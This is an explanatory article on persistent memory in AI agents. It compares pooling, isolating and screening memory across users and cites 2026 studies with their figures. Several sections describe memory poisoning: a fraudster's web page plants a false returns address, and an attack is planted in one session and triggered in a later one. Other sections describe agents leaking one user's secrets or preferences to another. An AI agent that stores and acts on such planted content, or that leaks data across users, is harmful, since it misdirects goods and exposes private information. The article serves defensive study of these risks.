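# Cross-session learning and contamination in persistent agent memory

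## What agents remember and how their memory is contaminated

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as querying a database or sending an email, and reading the results. By default, it starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. Persistent memory is text or records that an agent stores in one session and can retrieve in later ones. Storing it doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Developers add persistent memory so that an agent can keep a user's preferences and reuse methods that worked before. Some companies now also let agents that serve different people read the same memory. *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026) describes one such product, which Salesforce announced on 3 December 2026. If a customer tells a sales agent that their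 company plans to expand into Europe, a marketing agent could later use that information to plan campaigns.

Agent memory that carries useful remarks between conversations also carries false and private ones. Contamination is any stored content that makes an agent behave worse later or disclose information it should not, whether or not anyone intended it.

In an invented example, a software company's support agent serves the firms that use its ordering program. While helping a firm called Alder, the agent finds that clearing the program's cached table of exchange rates fixes a failing invoice export, and it stores the fix. A week later a second firm, Birch, asks where to return some faulty parts. The agent finds a false returns address for the supplier on a fraudster's web page and stores that too. A third firm, Cedar, will soon have both problems.

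### Memory, context and training

The context window is the text that a model can read at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its actions. A larger window improves recall within a session. Lin, Hao and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) that it does not create persistent memory, because nothing in the window passes automatically into later sessions. Training has lasting effects, but it changes the model's weights, so it affects everyone who uses the model, and nobody can open a file and delete one bad fact. Text saved in a memory store also lasts, and an administrator can read and edit it.

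Persistent memory also differs from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up passages in an existing collection of documents. An agent with persistent memory writes the collection itself, so anything it reads while working may end up there. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of such systems, explains that this undermines safety arguments that consider one task at a time. If an agent resets after each task, its designer can reason that it will behave well as long as the current prompt is clean and it has permission for its actions. A clean prompt is no longer enough once old records can influence new actions.

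*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a memory system as a triple, M = (S, W, R). S is the store, and each item in it, such as a fact or a preference, is called an entry. The write function, W, turns the agent's current context into an update of the store. The retrieval function, R, takes a query and returns a subset of the entries. When Cedar reports its failing export, R should match the report to Alder's fix and place that entry in the context window, where the model reads it next to Cedar's message.

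Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide writing to memory into two steps. A formation step F picks candidate entries out of what has just happened (φ), and an evolution step E fits them into the existing memory by merging duplicates, settling conflicts and discarding what seems useless. The new memory is then E(F(M, φ)), where M now stands for the contents of the store. E works partly on text that the agent wrote earlier. It includes consolidation, which means rewriting, merging or summarising stored material into shorter entries, and which can introduce an error even when every original observation was correct.

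Agents also differ in how they retrieve memories. Dash and colleagues studied two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Hermes loads a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) at the start of each session, so the model receives stored entries whether or not they are relevant to the task. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. The false address would therefore be in the prompt of every later Hermes session, but OpenClaw would not load it until somebody asked about returns.

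### Facts, experiences and procedures

Dash and colleagues distinguish three types of long-term memory. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as the supplier's returns address. Experience memory records past actions and their outcomes, such as Alder's export failing and then running after the agent cleared the table. Procedural memory holds steps to follow whenever a matching task comes up. Dash and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues for this division, but Hu and colleagues' own categories are factual memory, experiential memory and working memory, which holds material in use during a single task. An experience may be either a raw episode, which is the unedited record of one task attempt, or a lesson that a model has distilled from one or more episodes.

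A bad procedure usually does more damage than a bad fact. The model can weigh a fact against other evidence, so an agent that remembers the false address might still notice a different one on the supplier's own site. But if the address has become a step in a stored routine for returning parts, the agent follows the routine and sends the parcel there. Ding and colleagues make the same point about skills, as stored procedures are usually called, noting that calling a skill affects the world through the tools it uses.

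Mistakes in an agent's procedures can also become entrenched. Some agents revise their skills after each use, and Dash and colleagues observe that this loop treats every step that ran without an error as validated, then builds later versions around it. But a step can run without an error and still be wrong, such as posting a parcel to the wrong address.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this comparison experimentally in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*. They planted harmful content during one interaction and tried to trigger it in a later one, using seven models and simulated tools. They placed the content in the conversation history, a memory module or a library of skills. Their attack success rate is the share of runs that met hard-coded conditions for the attacker's goal, such as a particular value reaching a particular recipient. Attacks through skills had the highest success rate overall,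 at 45.3%. But for corrupted facts, such as the false address, attacks through conversation history succeeded most often, at 68.9%, compared with 58.8% for skills and 40.7% for the memory module.

Corrupted facts also last longer in skills than in conversation history. When Li and colleagues extended the corrupted-fact test to 20 interactions, the attack success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% through conversation history but only from 68.5% to 63.1% through skills, widening the gap from 5.8 to 22.4 percentage points. Bad procedures are therefore a concern partly because of how long they last. These rates measure how often attacks worked, not how much harm each one did, so any claim about harm has to rest on the argument that procedures control actions directly.

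### How an entry gets written

Dash and colleagues identify four channels into long-term memory. They separate them by what triggers the write and by what determines the content.

The simplest source of a memory is an explicit instruction. Somebody at Alder tells the agent to remember that the firm invoices in euros, and the agent stores exactly that. But a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them, so it can mistake a command on a web page for a request from its user.

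Many agents also have a standing policy in their system prompt to save relevant or important information. Any incoming content can then trigger a write, and the model judges what qualifies. The false address most plausibly enters memory this way. The fraudster's page doesn't have to tell the agent to remember anything, because a supplier's address looks like a detail a support agent should keep.

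In the third channel, the system has the model summarise the history into persistent memory when the context window fills up or the session ends. Prompts for this step typically don't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, so Birch's own words and the text of a stranger's web page go into the same summary.

Finally, an agent can turn a finished task into a skill. A new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user, or plain success can trigger this. Alder's fix is a recovery from an error, so the agent might write it up as a routine for failing exports without anyone asking.

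Only an explicit instruction is a direct write to memory. In the other three channels the model infers what to keep, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands finds little, and a planted entry can read exactly like a legitimate one.

### Who can read an entry

Dash and colleagues exclude shared stores, meaning memory that more than one user's agent can read, from their study. Their channels account for how the false address enters memory. Where it goes next depends on its scope, the set of users and agents allowed to read it.

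The narrowest case is a single session, where nothing persists. For memory that does persist, *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a memory system called MIXUA, sets out four scopes. An entry can be available to one user or all users and, separately, to one agent or all agents. If each client firm is a user, the scopes affect the two entries as follows.

| Scope | Alder's fix | The false address |
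|---|---|---|
| One session | Solves today's problem, then disappears | Can misdirect one return for Birch |
| One firm with one agent | Saves Alder time if the fault comes back | Misdirects Birch's later returns through the support agent |
| One firm with all its agents | Alder's other agents can use it | Birch's purchasing agent picks it up too |
| One agent with all firms | Cedar gets the fix at first contact | Cedar's parts go to the fraudster |
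| All firms and all agents | Adds little, since few other agents repair exports | Reaches every agent that ships goods, for any firm |

The bottom row shows that benefit and harm can grow at different rates. The fix has provided most of its value once every firm's support agent can read it, but the address continues to harm new victims.

Products define memory scopes differently. Tencent's Team Memory has four tiers: private, team, restricted (by user, role or agent) and one for a specific agent (Kerner, 2026, *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*). New items stay private until deliberately shared. Kerner found nothing in the documentation about how to correct or expire a fact that other agents have already read and reused. This gap matters more in team memory, where a wrong fact affects the whole team rather than making one person repeat an explanation.

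Choosing a scope involves two separate judgements, and Wang and colleagues write them as one condition:

Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e)

The audience of an entry e, Aud(e), is the set of user-agent pairs that may read it. G(e) is the set of pairs for which the entry is valid, and D(e) is the set it can reach without exposing the user it came from. Aud(e) must lie inside both. Alder's habit of rounding invoices to whole euros is not secret, but it is valid only for Alder. Alder's plan to change banks might interest many other firms but should reach none of them. The fix is both valid for other pairs and safe to share with them. For the false address, G(e) is empty because the address is valid for nobody, but the agent cannot tell this from the entry. The condition limits where a true entry may go but does not help determine whether an entry is true.

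### Four kinds of contamination

Poisoning is contamination that an attacker plants, such as the false address. In ordinary prompt injection, the malicious text has to be in the model's context each time the model acts. Dash and colleagues note that an attacker who targets memory needs only one successful write, because the agent later retrieves the entry as its own knowledge, possibly long after the web page has gone.

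Memory entries made without malicious intent can also do harm when an agent applies them to the wrong person. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination. In the paper's example, a user asks a hospital database agent to count last year's patients and correctly gets 0. A second user asks the same question, explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and correctly gets 2. The agent stores that definition. A third user then asks the question, meaning the calendar year, and wrongly gets 2, with no sign that anything has changed.

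Yang and colleagues sort such cases by whether the agent inherits the meaning of a term (as here), a way of transforming data (such as rounding costs to whole numbers), or a way of working (such as counting each patient once when the next user wants every occurrence counted). Labelling memories by owner does not reliably prevent this. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) reports an experiment in which the prompt marked every stored preference with its owner and gave the current user's preferences priority. Agents still misapplied other users' preferences, in one case for having the same drink hot and in another for flying business class. An agent could round Cedar's invoices to whole euros in much the same way.

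A memory entry can disclose private facts even when it is true and correctly understood. Suppose the entry with Alder's fix also mentions that the firm was exporting its invoices ahead of a sale to a competitor. When the agent reuses the entry for Cedar, the fix works, but Cedar's staff also learn about the sale. A test of whether the agent solved the problem would count this as a success. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Mudgal and colleagues of the simplest kind of leak, in which retrieval from a pooled store returned entries belonging to another user. In those experiments, which used synthetic users, partitioning the store or checking ownership could prevent the leak. Neither measure helps once someone has decided to share an entry that contains a secret. A fixed list of sensitive topics is also inadequate. Wang and colleagues took the privacy labels for their simulated users from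 individual survey answers, and the same category of fact could be private for one person and open for another.

The remaining kind of contamination comes from the agent's own notes. Lin and colleagues cite experiments by Mao and colleagues in which stored notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had, and editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less. Ding and colleagues add that consolidation can drop an identifier or date that a later action needs, and that a lesson from one failed attempt can become a general rule. For example, Alder's fix for a failed export, clearing the exchange-rate table, might be safe only in version 7 of the ordering program. After two rewrites, the note could omit the version and tell the agent to clear the table whenever an export fails. On Cedar's older version, that would erase rates that nobody can recover.

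These kinds overlap. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for cases in which an agent reuses bad material that summarisation has transformed. A summary of Birch's session might keep the returns address but omit that it came from an unknown web page. The planted entry would then look just like something Birch's staff told the agent.

### The trade-off

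Without a further check, any mechanism that carries Alder's fix to Cedar will also carry the false address. Dash and colleagues see the same tension inside a single agent's memory. Hermes, which writes and loads memory more freely than OpenClaw, stored the attacker's instruction in about 67% of test cases, compared with 34% for OpenClaw. They conclude that agents which use memory more freely are proportionally easier to poison. Results from two agents running the same model are weak evidence that the relationship is proportional, though its direction is what one would expect.

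There are four competing positions on what to do about contamination. Under pooling, lessons from all users go into a shared store, on the bet that agents gain more from one another's work than they lose from the bad entries that come with it. Under isolation, each user's memory stays separate, and the agent has to work out Alder's fix again for Cedar. Under screening, entries cross between users only after a check. A write gate decides whether to store a candidate entry at all, quarantine holds it where it cannot influence the agent, and promotion moves it to a wider scope once it passes. The fourth position is to keep provenance, a record of where each entry came from and what changed it along the way, and to limit the entry's authority accordingly. For example, an agent might use an address from an unknown web page when answering a question but could not ship anything to it.

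## The case for pooling experience across users

Supporters of pooling argue that keeping each user's history separate wastes effort. Cedar's agent has to work out an exchange-rate fix already found for Alder, and so does the agent of every other firm with the same fault. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes each user as "forced to rediscover solutions independently". *Learning from Others, Acting for You* calls this an experience-reachability bottleneck, meaning that the useful lesson exists in a history the agent cannot read.

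Pooling could also make lessons more accurate. When an export runs after Alder's agent clears the table, the agent has seen only one success and can't tell whether the remedy works generally or just happened to work that time. Suppose twenty firms try the same remedy and it fails only for those on older versions of the program. Comparing their sessions would show where the remedy applies. Ma and colleagues call such a comparison a natural ablation, because the skill stays the same while the users, tasks and environments vary. If they are right, a shared store can expose errors that would remain permanently in a private one.

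An agent that keeps failing at something has no success of its own to learn from. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a planning task that combined a factory's opening backlog and first week's demand into one figure. An agent that had learned alone entered the whole figure as backlog and then added the demand again. Its stored skill included an instruction to check the total afterwards, but no method for splitting the figure. A second agent, running the same model (Kimi K2.5), had a skill with the correct formula and passed. An agent running a different model, Qwen3.6-Plus, had written that formula after a similar problem. Its first version had one task's week number built in, and the agent generalised it two rounds later.

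### What agents send to the pool

Ma and colleagues' system, SkillClaw, collects complete sessions, including users' prompts, the agent's actions and any error messages. A central agent called the evolver groups the sessions by the skill they used and reads the successes and failures together. It can then revise the skill, write a new one or make no change. At night the system runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and it deploys a new version to all users only if it did better.

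Ma and colleagues ran SkillClaw for six simulated days with eight simulated users. Scores rose by 6.3 to 11.8 percentage points in all four reported task categories. This is weak evidence for pooling because the baseline was the set of skills everyone had on the first day, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from learning from other users rather than from learning in general. Some of the gain doesn't seem to reflect learning at all. On safety tasks, the score stayed at 24% for four days while the system accepted three nights of changes, then rose to 32% after a night when it only retested the same skills. On search tasks, 4.6 of the 11.8 points appeared in the same way.

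FederatedSkill uses a better baseline, the same agents learning alone. It also sends less to the pool, because the record of each attempt stays with the user. Each user's agent turns an attempt into a patch that lists files to add, change or delete in its skill library, and uploads it with the task's score and a one-sentence summary. The system's name comes from federated learning, which trains a joint model from devices' weight updates without collecting their data. A server agent keeps a table of which kinds of work each client can do and notes on that client's typical mistakes, and uses both to write each client a separate library.

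Yang and colleagues tested FederatedSkill with three clients on 20 families of tasks, mostly office work. When all the clients ran the same model, sharing raised the average success rate from 37.4% to 45.8%. The average gain was 5.8 points with three different models, and 4.8 points when the clients also used different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The paper's headline figure, a gain of up to 44.4%, comes from one client on one family of tasks, the factory planning described above.

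Yang and colleagues compared the tailored libraries with a single skill shared by all clients on five of the task families, and the tailored libraries scored 9.8 to 12.2 points higher. The single skill did not help the client running Qwen3.6-Plus, which scored 48.8% on those families both with it and, according to the paper's main results, when learning alone. The other two clients gained roughly 5 and 7 points from it.

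Tailoring didn't prevent every bad transfer. One client contributed a file of field names that suited the tasks seen so far, in areas such as retail and schools, and the server passed it to the client running Kimi K2.5. When that client got a task about data-centre hardware, it used generic field names instead of the ones in the task's instructions, and failed. The Qwen client, which had never received the file, read the instructions and passed. Nobody had planted the file, and it was accurate for the tasks it came from. Under MIXUA's audience rule, the file's audience had grown beyond the clients for which it was valid.

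Yang and colleagues also measured how much sensitive information the patches revealed. Of the 1,123 sensitive details they listed in the records of attempts, 5.08% appeared in the outgoing patches, against 52% in ordinary summaries of the same records. The updates the server sent back contained 0.09%, and the clients' accumulated libraries contained 3.12% at the end. These rates were measured on benchmark tasks, and the system offers no formal privacy guarantee.

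### Sharing methods but not preferences

ShareMem, the system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, shares knowledge of how to do a task across users but keeps details specific to each user private. Each user has separate private sets of lessons and preferences, and a single shared store holds only lessons.

Lessons reach the shared store in two steps:

(E′, Δ) = U_local(E, τ)

S′ = U_shared(S, Δ)

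Let τ be the record of Alder's session and E the set of lessons already in Alder's memory. A language model acting as local manager (U_local) looks up to five similar lessons in E, then adds, replaces or removes a lesson, or does nothing. It is instructed to replace specific values with blanks, so "invoice in euros" should become a reminder to find out which currency the client uses. The results are Alder's updated memory, E′, and the list of accepted edits, Δ.

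The shared manager (U_shared) receives only Δ. It compares each edit with similar lessons in the shared store, S, and decides separately how to handle it, so a lesson that Alder's manager deletes can survive in its shared version. The shared store stays the same when Alder's memory doesn't change.

When Cedar reports its failing export, ShareMem draws up to 25 candidate lessons from Cedar's own memory and up to 25 from the shared store. It ranks them together and keeps five, so a shared lesson is included only if it is more relevant than Cedar's own. Lessons from the closest setting, such as the same website, have priority, and lessons from elsewhere fill any remaining places. Preferences come only from Cedar's memory, and the agent receives up to ten at the start and can search for more as it works. The agent can therefore learn from a shared lesson that the currency matters and find the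 right currency in Cedar's own memory.

The paper tests this with four models, comparing the system with an otherwise identical one that doesn't share lessons between users. On Mind2Web, a benchmark built from recorded pages of real websites, the agent has to choose the same page element and action as a human did at each step. None of the 20 simulated users had earlier experience of the websites they were tested on. With Qwen 3.6-27B, the success rate per step was 36.9% without memory, 43.1% with the user's own lessons and 47.2% with shared lessons as well. Across the four models, sharing raised the success rate by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points over users' own memory alone.

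The other two benchmarks involve preferences. In VitaBench 2.0, 56 users ask for deliveries, services in shops and travel bookings, and a task counts as a success only if the agent meets every requirement. MemoryCode tests whether an agent follows coding rules, such as how to name functions, that a user gave in earlier sessions. For both, the paper also reports results for a broader form of pooling, in which agents can read other users' preferences too. The table shows the change in score, in points, for each form of pooling compared with keeping everything local.

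| Model | VitaBench 2.0, lessons shared | VitaBench 2.0, preferences shared too | MemoryCode, lessons shared | MemoryCode, preferences shared too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | +2.16 | −1.03 | +2.91 | +0.97 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | +2.46 | +1.42 | +0.16 | −1.16 |
| Gemma 4-26B | +1.34 | −0.09 | +1.39 | −6.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.25 | +1.08 | +0.94 | −5.09 |

Sharing lessons helped every time, though usually only a little. Sharing preferences as well made agents perform worse than no sharing in five of the eight comparisons, even though the system labelled each preference with its owner and reserved seven of the ten places for the current user.

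An audit of the failures explains part of this. Among failed tasks in which the agent had seen other people's preferences, a model judge confirmed that the agent had wrongly applied such a preference in 3.45% of cases on VitaBench 2.0 and 3.38% on MemoryCode. The rate was highest for Gemma on MemoryCode, at 10.69%, where sharing preferences also did the most damage. These figures are probably too low, since the judge rechecked only the cases a first pass had flagged. But most of the failures must have had other causes, one of which may be that other people's preferences crowded out the user's own.

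A user's own preferences raised scores far more than lessons shared across users. On VitaBench 2.0, access to those preferences raised Qwen's score from 7.0% to 26.9%, and shared lessons then added about two points. Lessons seem to help an agent use preferences well. On MemoryCode, local and shared lessons together added 9.5 points when Qwen could search the user's preferences during the task, but only 1.4 points when it had only the ones it received at the start.

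These results don't support pooling everything. When the MemoryCode store grew without any entries being revised or removed, it reached between 462 and 493 shared lessons and scored 1.2 to 6.6 points lower than the edited version. The edited shared stores held 40, 17 and 1 lessons. Near-duplicates probably crowd out more useful entries because there are only five places to fill. However, repeated rewriting can also damage a store's contents.

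### Choosing an audience for each lesson

ShareMem makes each lesson available to either one user or everybody. MIXUA, from Wang and colleagues, chooses among the four scopes set out in section 1, so it can also restrict a lesson to one agent. Its audience rule limits where an entry may go for both privacy and validity reasons, and it enforces the two limits differently.

To protect privacy, a model first splits the record of each task into a reusable part and a protected part. In Alder's case, the fix should go into the reusable part, with any identifying file paths made generic, and the plan to change banks should go into the protected part. Two separate writers then turn the parts into entries, and neither sees the other's material. The system labels each entry by the part it came from, and entries from the protected part can only go into the user's own memory. A writer's mistake therefore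 can't expose anything in the protected part, but if the split wrongly puts the bank plan in the reusable part, the writer can share it.

Validity has no such barrier. The writer sets a lesson's scope, meaning who could use it, after seeing a single attempt, so the scope can easily be too wide or too narrow. In an optional review after each round, a model reads the whole store, widens or narrows the scope of entries to correct this, and merges duplicates, but it cannot move a protected entry to where other users would see it.

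To test MIXUA, Wang and colleagues built CrossLearnBench, which measures task success, personalisation and privacy together. In the main experiment, five synthetic users work with seven agents on 178 tasks from existing benchmarks, mainly programming and spreadsheets. The experiment has three rounds of 171 attempts, and the memory learns after each round. In the first round only, users specify a summary document's filename, date format, section order and one kind of formatting to avoid. A program checks whether the agents still comply later. The researchers also put private details in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-completed loan application, and searched for those details in places where they should never appear.

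They compared MIXUA with stores that had only one scope. The gains below are in percentage points over having no memory, for rounds two and three. The column for strangers' tasks covers tasks that only other users with other agents had tried before. Costs include writing the memory.

| Who can read the memory | Gain in pass rate | Gain on strangers' tasks | Preferences kept | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
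| Nobody (no memory) | – | – | 11% | $0.30 |
| One user with one agent | +4.3 | +1.6 | 80% | $0.60 |
| One user with all agents | +8.8 | +3.3 | 37% | $1.24 |
| One agent with all users | +5.1 | +3.3 | 12% | $0.66 |
| Everyone | +11.5 | +8.9 | 11% | $1.77 |
| Four scopes (MIXUA with review) | +16.3 | +13.9 | 89% | $3.43 |
| Four scopes, with a coding agent as writer and reviewer | +14.0 | +10.7 | 86% | $1.22 |

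While working on a programming task for one user, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol learned that file operations in the Dart language already raise a suitable error, so a program should let that error through. An agent running GPT-5.6 Luna later met the same task while working for a different user. It passed all three runs with the lesson, after failing all three without memory because it tried each time to create an error of a type that Dart doesn't allow.

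Luna had the same task that Sol had solved, though, and 149 of the benchmark's 171 second-round attempts repeated a task from the first round, so a gain could come from remembering an answer. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues drew tasks at random from a pool of 546 over eight rounds, so that most were new to every user and agent. On the new tasks, MIXUA gained 10.1 points over no memory, the store that everyone could read gained 5.5, and private memory gained 2.5. These are probably the best figures available for how much other users' experience helps with unfamiliar tasks.

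The main table makes the four scopes look somewhat more important for task success than they are, because its everyone-only store learned only from the reusable part of each record. When Wang and colleagues gave that store the protected part too, its gain rose to 13.2 points, and to 12.6 on strangers' tasks, which is close to MIXUA's 13.9. It still kept only 15% of preferences, and in 5.5% of probes, one user's preference appeared in another user's memory.

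Most of the improvement in task success thus seems to come from the scope that everyone can read, while the user's own scopes store the preferences. Removing the everyone scope from MIXUA (without review) cut its gain from 15.3 to 9.0 points. Removing either of the scopes tied to a particular agent barely changed the gain, though both mattered in tests designed to need them. In one of these tests, a user asked one agent not to share some work details. Without the scope for one user with one agent, the details reached the user's other agents in 95% of cases, compared with 22% with it.

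In another experiment, Wang and colleagues froze the finished memory stores and swapped the entries tied to particular users and agents between owners. The agents passed about as many new tasks as before, but they followed only 21% to 33% of their users' preferences, compared with 76% to 95% with the right memory. For tasks of this kind, then, agents could use other users' experience about as well as their own users', but they still needed the right person's preferences.

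MIXUA also kept nearly all of the planted secrets private. Agents that used it opened the planted files in 11% to 26% of attempts, compared with 8% for agents without memory, so there were many opportunities for a leak. In one case an agent copied a name, birth date, age and address from a passport form into its record, but none of them reached the memory. Three of MIXUA's four versions let no private fact into a forbidden scope in about 18,000 checks each. The fourth, which had a coding agent as writer and no review, let four through. Preferences leaked more often, in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. Every check included a search for exact wording, but only a fifth also used a model to look for paraphrases, so the checks may have missed some reworded secrets.

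### Where the gains shrink

Other people's experience helps users most when they have little of their own. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* shows this by assigning the same Mind2Web tasks to users in different ways. Sharing added 4.10 points when users had no earlier experience with the test website and 1.30 when they had some in about half of cases. When they nearly always had some, sharing lowered the score by 0.13. Pooling would help Cedar when it first meets a fault, and it would help any new customer. Alder, which already has the fix in its own memory, would gain almost nothing by contributing it.

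The quality of the experience matters even more. The Mind2Web lessons came from human demonstrations. When the researchers replaced these with agents' own attempts, including failed actions, the score fell from 46.6% to 40.7% with sharing and from 41.9% to 40.4% with local memory. The advantage of sharing shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. This seriously weakens the case for pooling, because agents in a live product learn mostly from their own attempts.

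Filtering out the worst attempts helps. In another test, agents started with empty memories and stored an attempt only if enough of its steps were correct. Sharing then added between 0.7 and 3.1 points, depending on the threshold. But the filter used the human's answers to determine which steps were correct. Most of the other experiments had a similar advantage. On VitaBench 2.0, ShareMem learned only from tasks that had received full marks. MIXUA's writers receive each attempt's pass or fail result, and FederatedSkill's patches include a score. The support agent in the running example would sometimes have a substitute for a grader, since Alder's export either runs or fails, but nothing in Birch's session would reveal that the returns address was false.

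The experiments don't show that larger pools work better, either. Wang and colleagues tested populations of 5, 20 and 100 users. MIXUA's gains over no memory were 8.9, 10.9 and 5.8 points, and those of the store that everyone could read were 7.8, 8.7 and 7.3. They ran each size only once, so the differences may be noise. Still, if the main problem were that each user sees too few tasks, one might expect sharing to help more as the number of contributors grew.

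Pooling can also be expensive. In the main experiment, the agents' own work with MIXUA and its review cost about $193 per run, and writing the memory cost another $1,191. Using a coding agent as the writer cut the writing cost to $418 and lost only 2.3 points of the gain, so much of the expense looks avoidable.

These experiments used simulated users or users from benchmarks rather than observing real people, although GitHub has run A/B tests of the shared memory in its Copilot coding assistant. Real users also belong to teams and companies, but each of MIXUA's four scopes reaches either a single user or all of them. None would fit a project that three departments at Alder share and nobody else may know about.

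The experiments also had no attackers. Yang and colleagues assume that everyone in the federation is trustworthy, and Wang and colleagues leave defences against deliberately misleading lessons to later work. The gains therefore measure the benefit of pooling among honest contributors. The safeguards are meant to protect private facts and preferences, so they would offer limited help against dishonest contributors. A supplier's returns address is neither, so MIXUA could well classify it as useful to everyone. ShareMem's instructions to leave out names and addresses would probably keep the fraudster's address out of its shared store, but they wouldn't keep out a bad procedure, such as taking a returns address from the first web page an agent finds.

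## The case for isolating each user's memory

If the support agent kept each firm's memory separate, the fraudster's returns address would stay in Birch's memory. Birch would still lose parcels, but Cedar's would go to the real supplier. The system could protect Cedar without detecting that the address was false, because it would only need to identify which firm had logged in. Ordinary code can do that without a language model.

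The pooling systems mostly rely on a model to make a harder decision, such as whether a lesson will help other people or contains a secret, and the model can get this wrong on any entry. Isolation limits the damage from mistakes that nobody notices, because a bad entry stays with the user whose agent stored it. *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls shared memory "the shortest path for a single affected session to contaminate every other one". It advises developers to partition memory by session, user, tenant, agent or group, depending on the workload. (A tenant is an organisation that shares a system with other customers, as Alder does.) It also recommends checking stored entries for unauthorised changes.

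### Non-interference

The strictest form of isolation is a property that computer security calls non-interference: what one user enters cannot change what another receives. Let H be everything that all the firms have entered so far, and let H∖Alder be the same history without anything from Alder. Alder does not interfere with Cedar if, for every possible history,

out_Cedar(H) = out_Cedar(H∖Alder)

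where out_Cedar is what the agent returns to Cedar. Language models choose their words partly at random, so for an agent the two sides have to be probabilities of each possible answer.

If this equation holds, Cedar can't learn Alder's secrets, inherit its rounding habits or be harmed by anything Alder's agent stored by mistake. Cedar also can't benefit from Alder's fix. A system that satisfies the equation for every pair of users cannot learn across users, so any sharing requires a weaker property.

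Lin and colleagues define one, which they call principal-scoped retrieval. A principal is a party that the system can identify, such as a user or an agent. For every query q and principal π, the retrieval function R must satisfy

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}

Retrieval may then return only entries whose scope includes whoever is asking. This rule allows deliberate sharing but doesn't prevent all interference between users. Suppose a system finds the five entries closest to Cedar's query and then drops any that belong to other firms. If Alder owns four of the five, Cedar gets only one entry, even if it has many other relevant ones. The system meets the condition because Cedar sees none of Alder's entries, but those entries have still changed Cedar's answer. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) proposes a system for governing agent memory that avoids this problem by filtering entries by permission before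 ranking them.

### Three places for the check

A developer can keep users' entries apart at three points. With separate stores, each firm has its own database, and Cedar's session opens only Cedar's. With an ownership filter, all entries are in one database, each labelled with its owner, and code adds a condition to every query in Cedar's session so that the database returns only Cedar's entries. With a check on returned context, code removes any retrieved entries that belong to somebody else before the model reads them.

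Mudgal and colleagues tested all three measures on the pooled-store leaks they studied in *MemLeak* (2026). According to Lin and colleagues, each measure could block the leak by itself. This means a developer can use one as a backup for another. But an ownership check works only if the label is right. If consolidation merged a note from Alder with one from Cedar and labelled the result as Cedar's, all three measures would let it through. Lin and colleagues therefore call for a separate check before a system releases summaries of several entries.

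All three measures act before the model sees the text. A filter on the agent's replies acts after the model has read the other user's entries, and the model may reveal them in words the filter doesn't recognise. Counting leaks isn't enough to judge any of these measures, since an agent that refuses every question leaks nothing. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark of 91 long episodes in which several people use the same agent, scores agents on preventing leaks, being useful and forgetting what users ask them to delete. It found a consistent tension among the three goals.

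### Why the boundary should be code

*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) considers an agent that can query a database holding the records of many hotels. A developer could instruct the model to request only records from the current user's hotel, but that instruction is just text in the context window and has no priority over an attacker's text. If a filter misses a fraction p of harmful requests and the system receives N of them, the expected number of disclosures is pN. With one miss in 10,000 and 50,000 harmful requests a month, that is five disclosures a month.

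The paper proposes instead that the server get the hotel from the user's login, and that the model's requests specify only the information needed. Because the model has no way to specify a hotel, it can't select the wrong one, even if an attacker has thoroughly misled it.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, generalise this argument. Developers mark which parts of the context window are instructions and which are documents, but the marks are also text, so an attacker can imitate them. Any method that separates commands from data by examining the content therefore relies on text the attacker may have written. They conclude that some input will have a nonzero chance of fooling any such method, including a second model acting as a guard. To guarantee the separation, a component outside the model must label text according to the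 channel it came through, using labels the attacker can't forge.

They point out that web developers made the same mistake. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a database command into a form, and a vulnerable website pastes it into its own command and runs it. Keyword filters caught some of these attacks, but developers solved the problem by sending commands and values to the database separately, so that nothing typed into the form could run as a command. The solution to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in other visitors' browsers, also included a fixed rule, which limits the scripts a browser may run.

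Bhattarai and Vu compare agent memory to cookies, the records a browser keeps between visits to a website. In their example, a research group's agent learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and saves them in a shared playbook. When a colleague later asks what the group has been doing, the agent's summary reveals unpublished work. The leak happens without an attack because the agent saves whatever improves its performance and has no way to mark what is sensitive to one person.

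In Trinity, the architecture Bhattarai and Vu propose, the model can only suggest a memory write, stating its content and scope. A checker written in ordinary code then allows or refuses the write, and by default it refuses anything bound for another user's memory or for everyone's. An attacker might persuade the model to suggest such a write, but persuasion has no effect on the checker. Bhattarai and Vu don't expect better training to make the checker unnecessary, because even a perfectly aligned model can't verify where a piece of text came from. An attacker can fake any evidence of origin that appears in the model's input.

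The theorem establishes only that the probability is above zero. It could be one in ten or one in a trillion, and experiments are needed to find out which. The figures given for Trinity are targets rather than results: no leaks between scopes, less than 5% of legitimate work wrongly blocked, and less than a 10% loss in task success. The comparison with databases is also imperfect, since a model has to read a memory entry as text to use it. The comparison works best for isolation between users, because the model never receives other users' entries and so doesn't have to separate them from the current user's.

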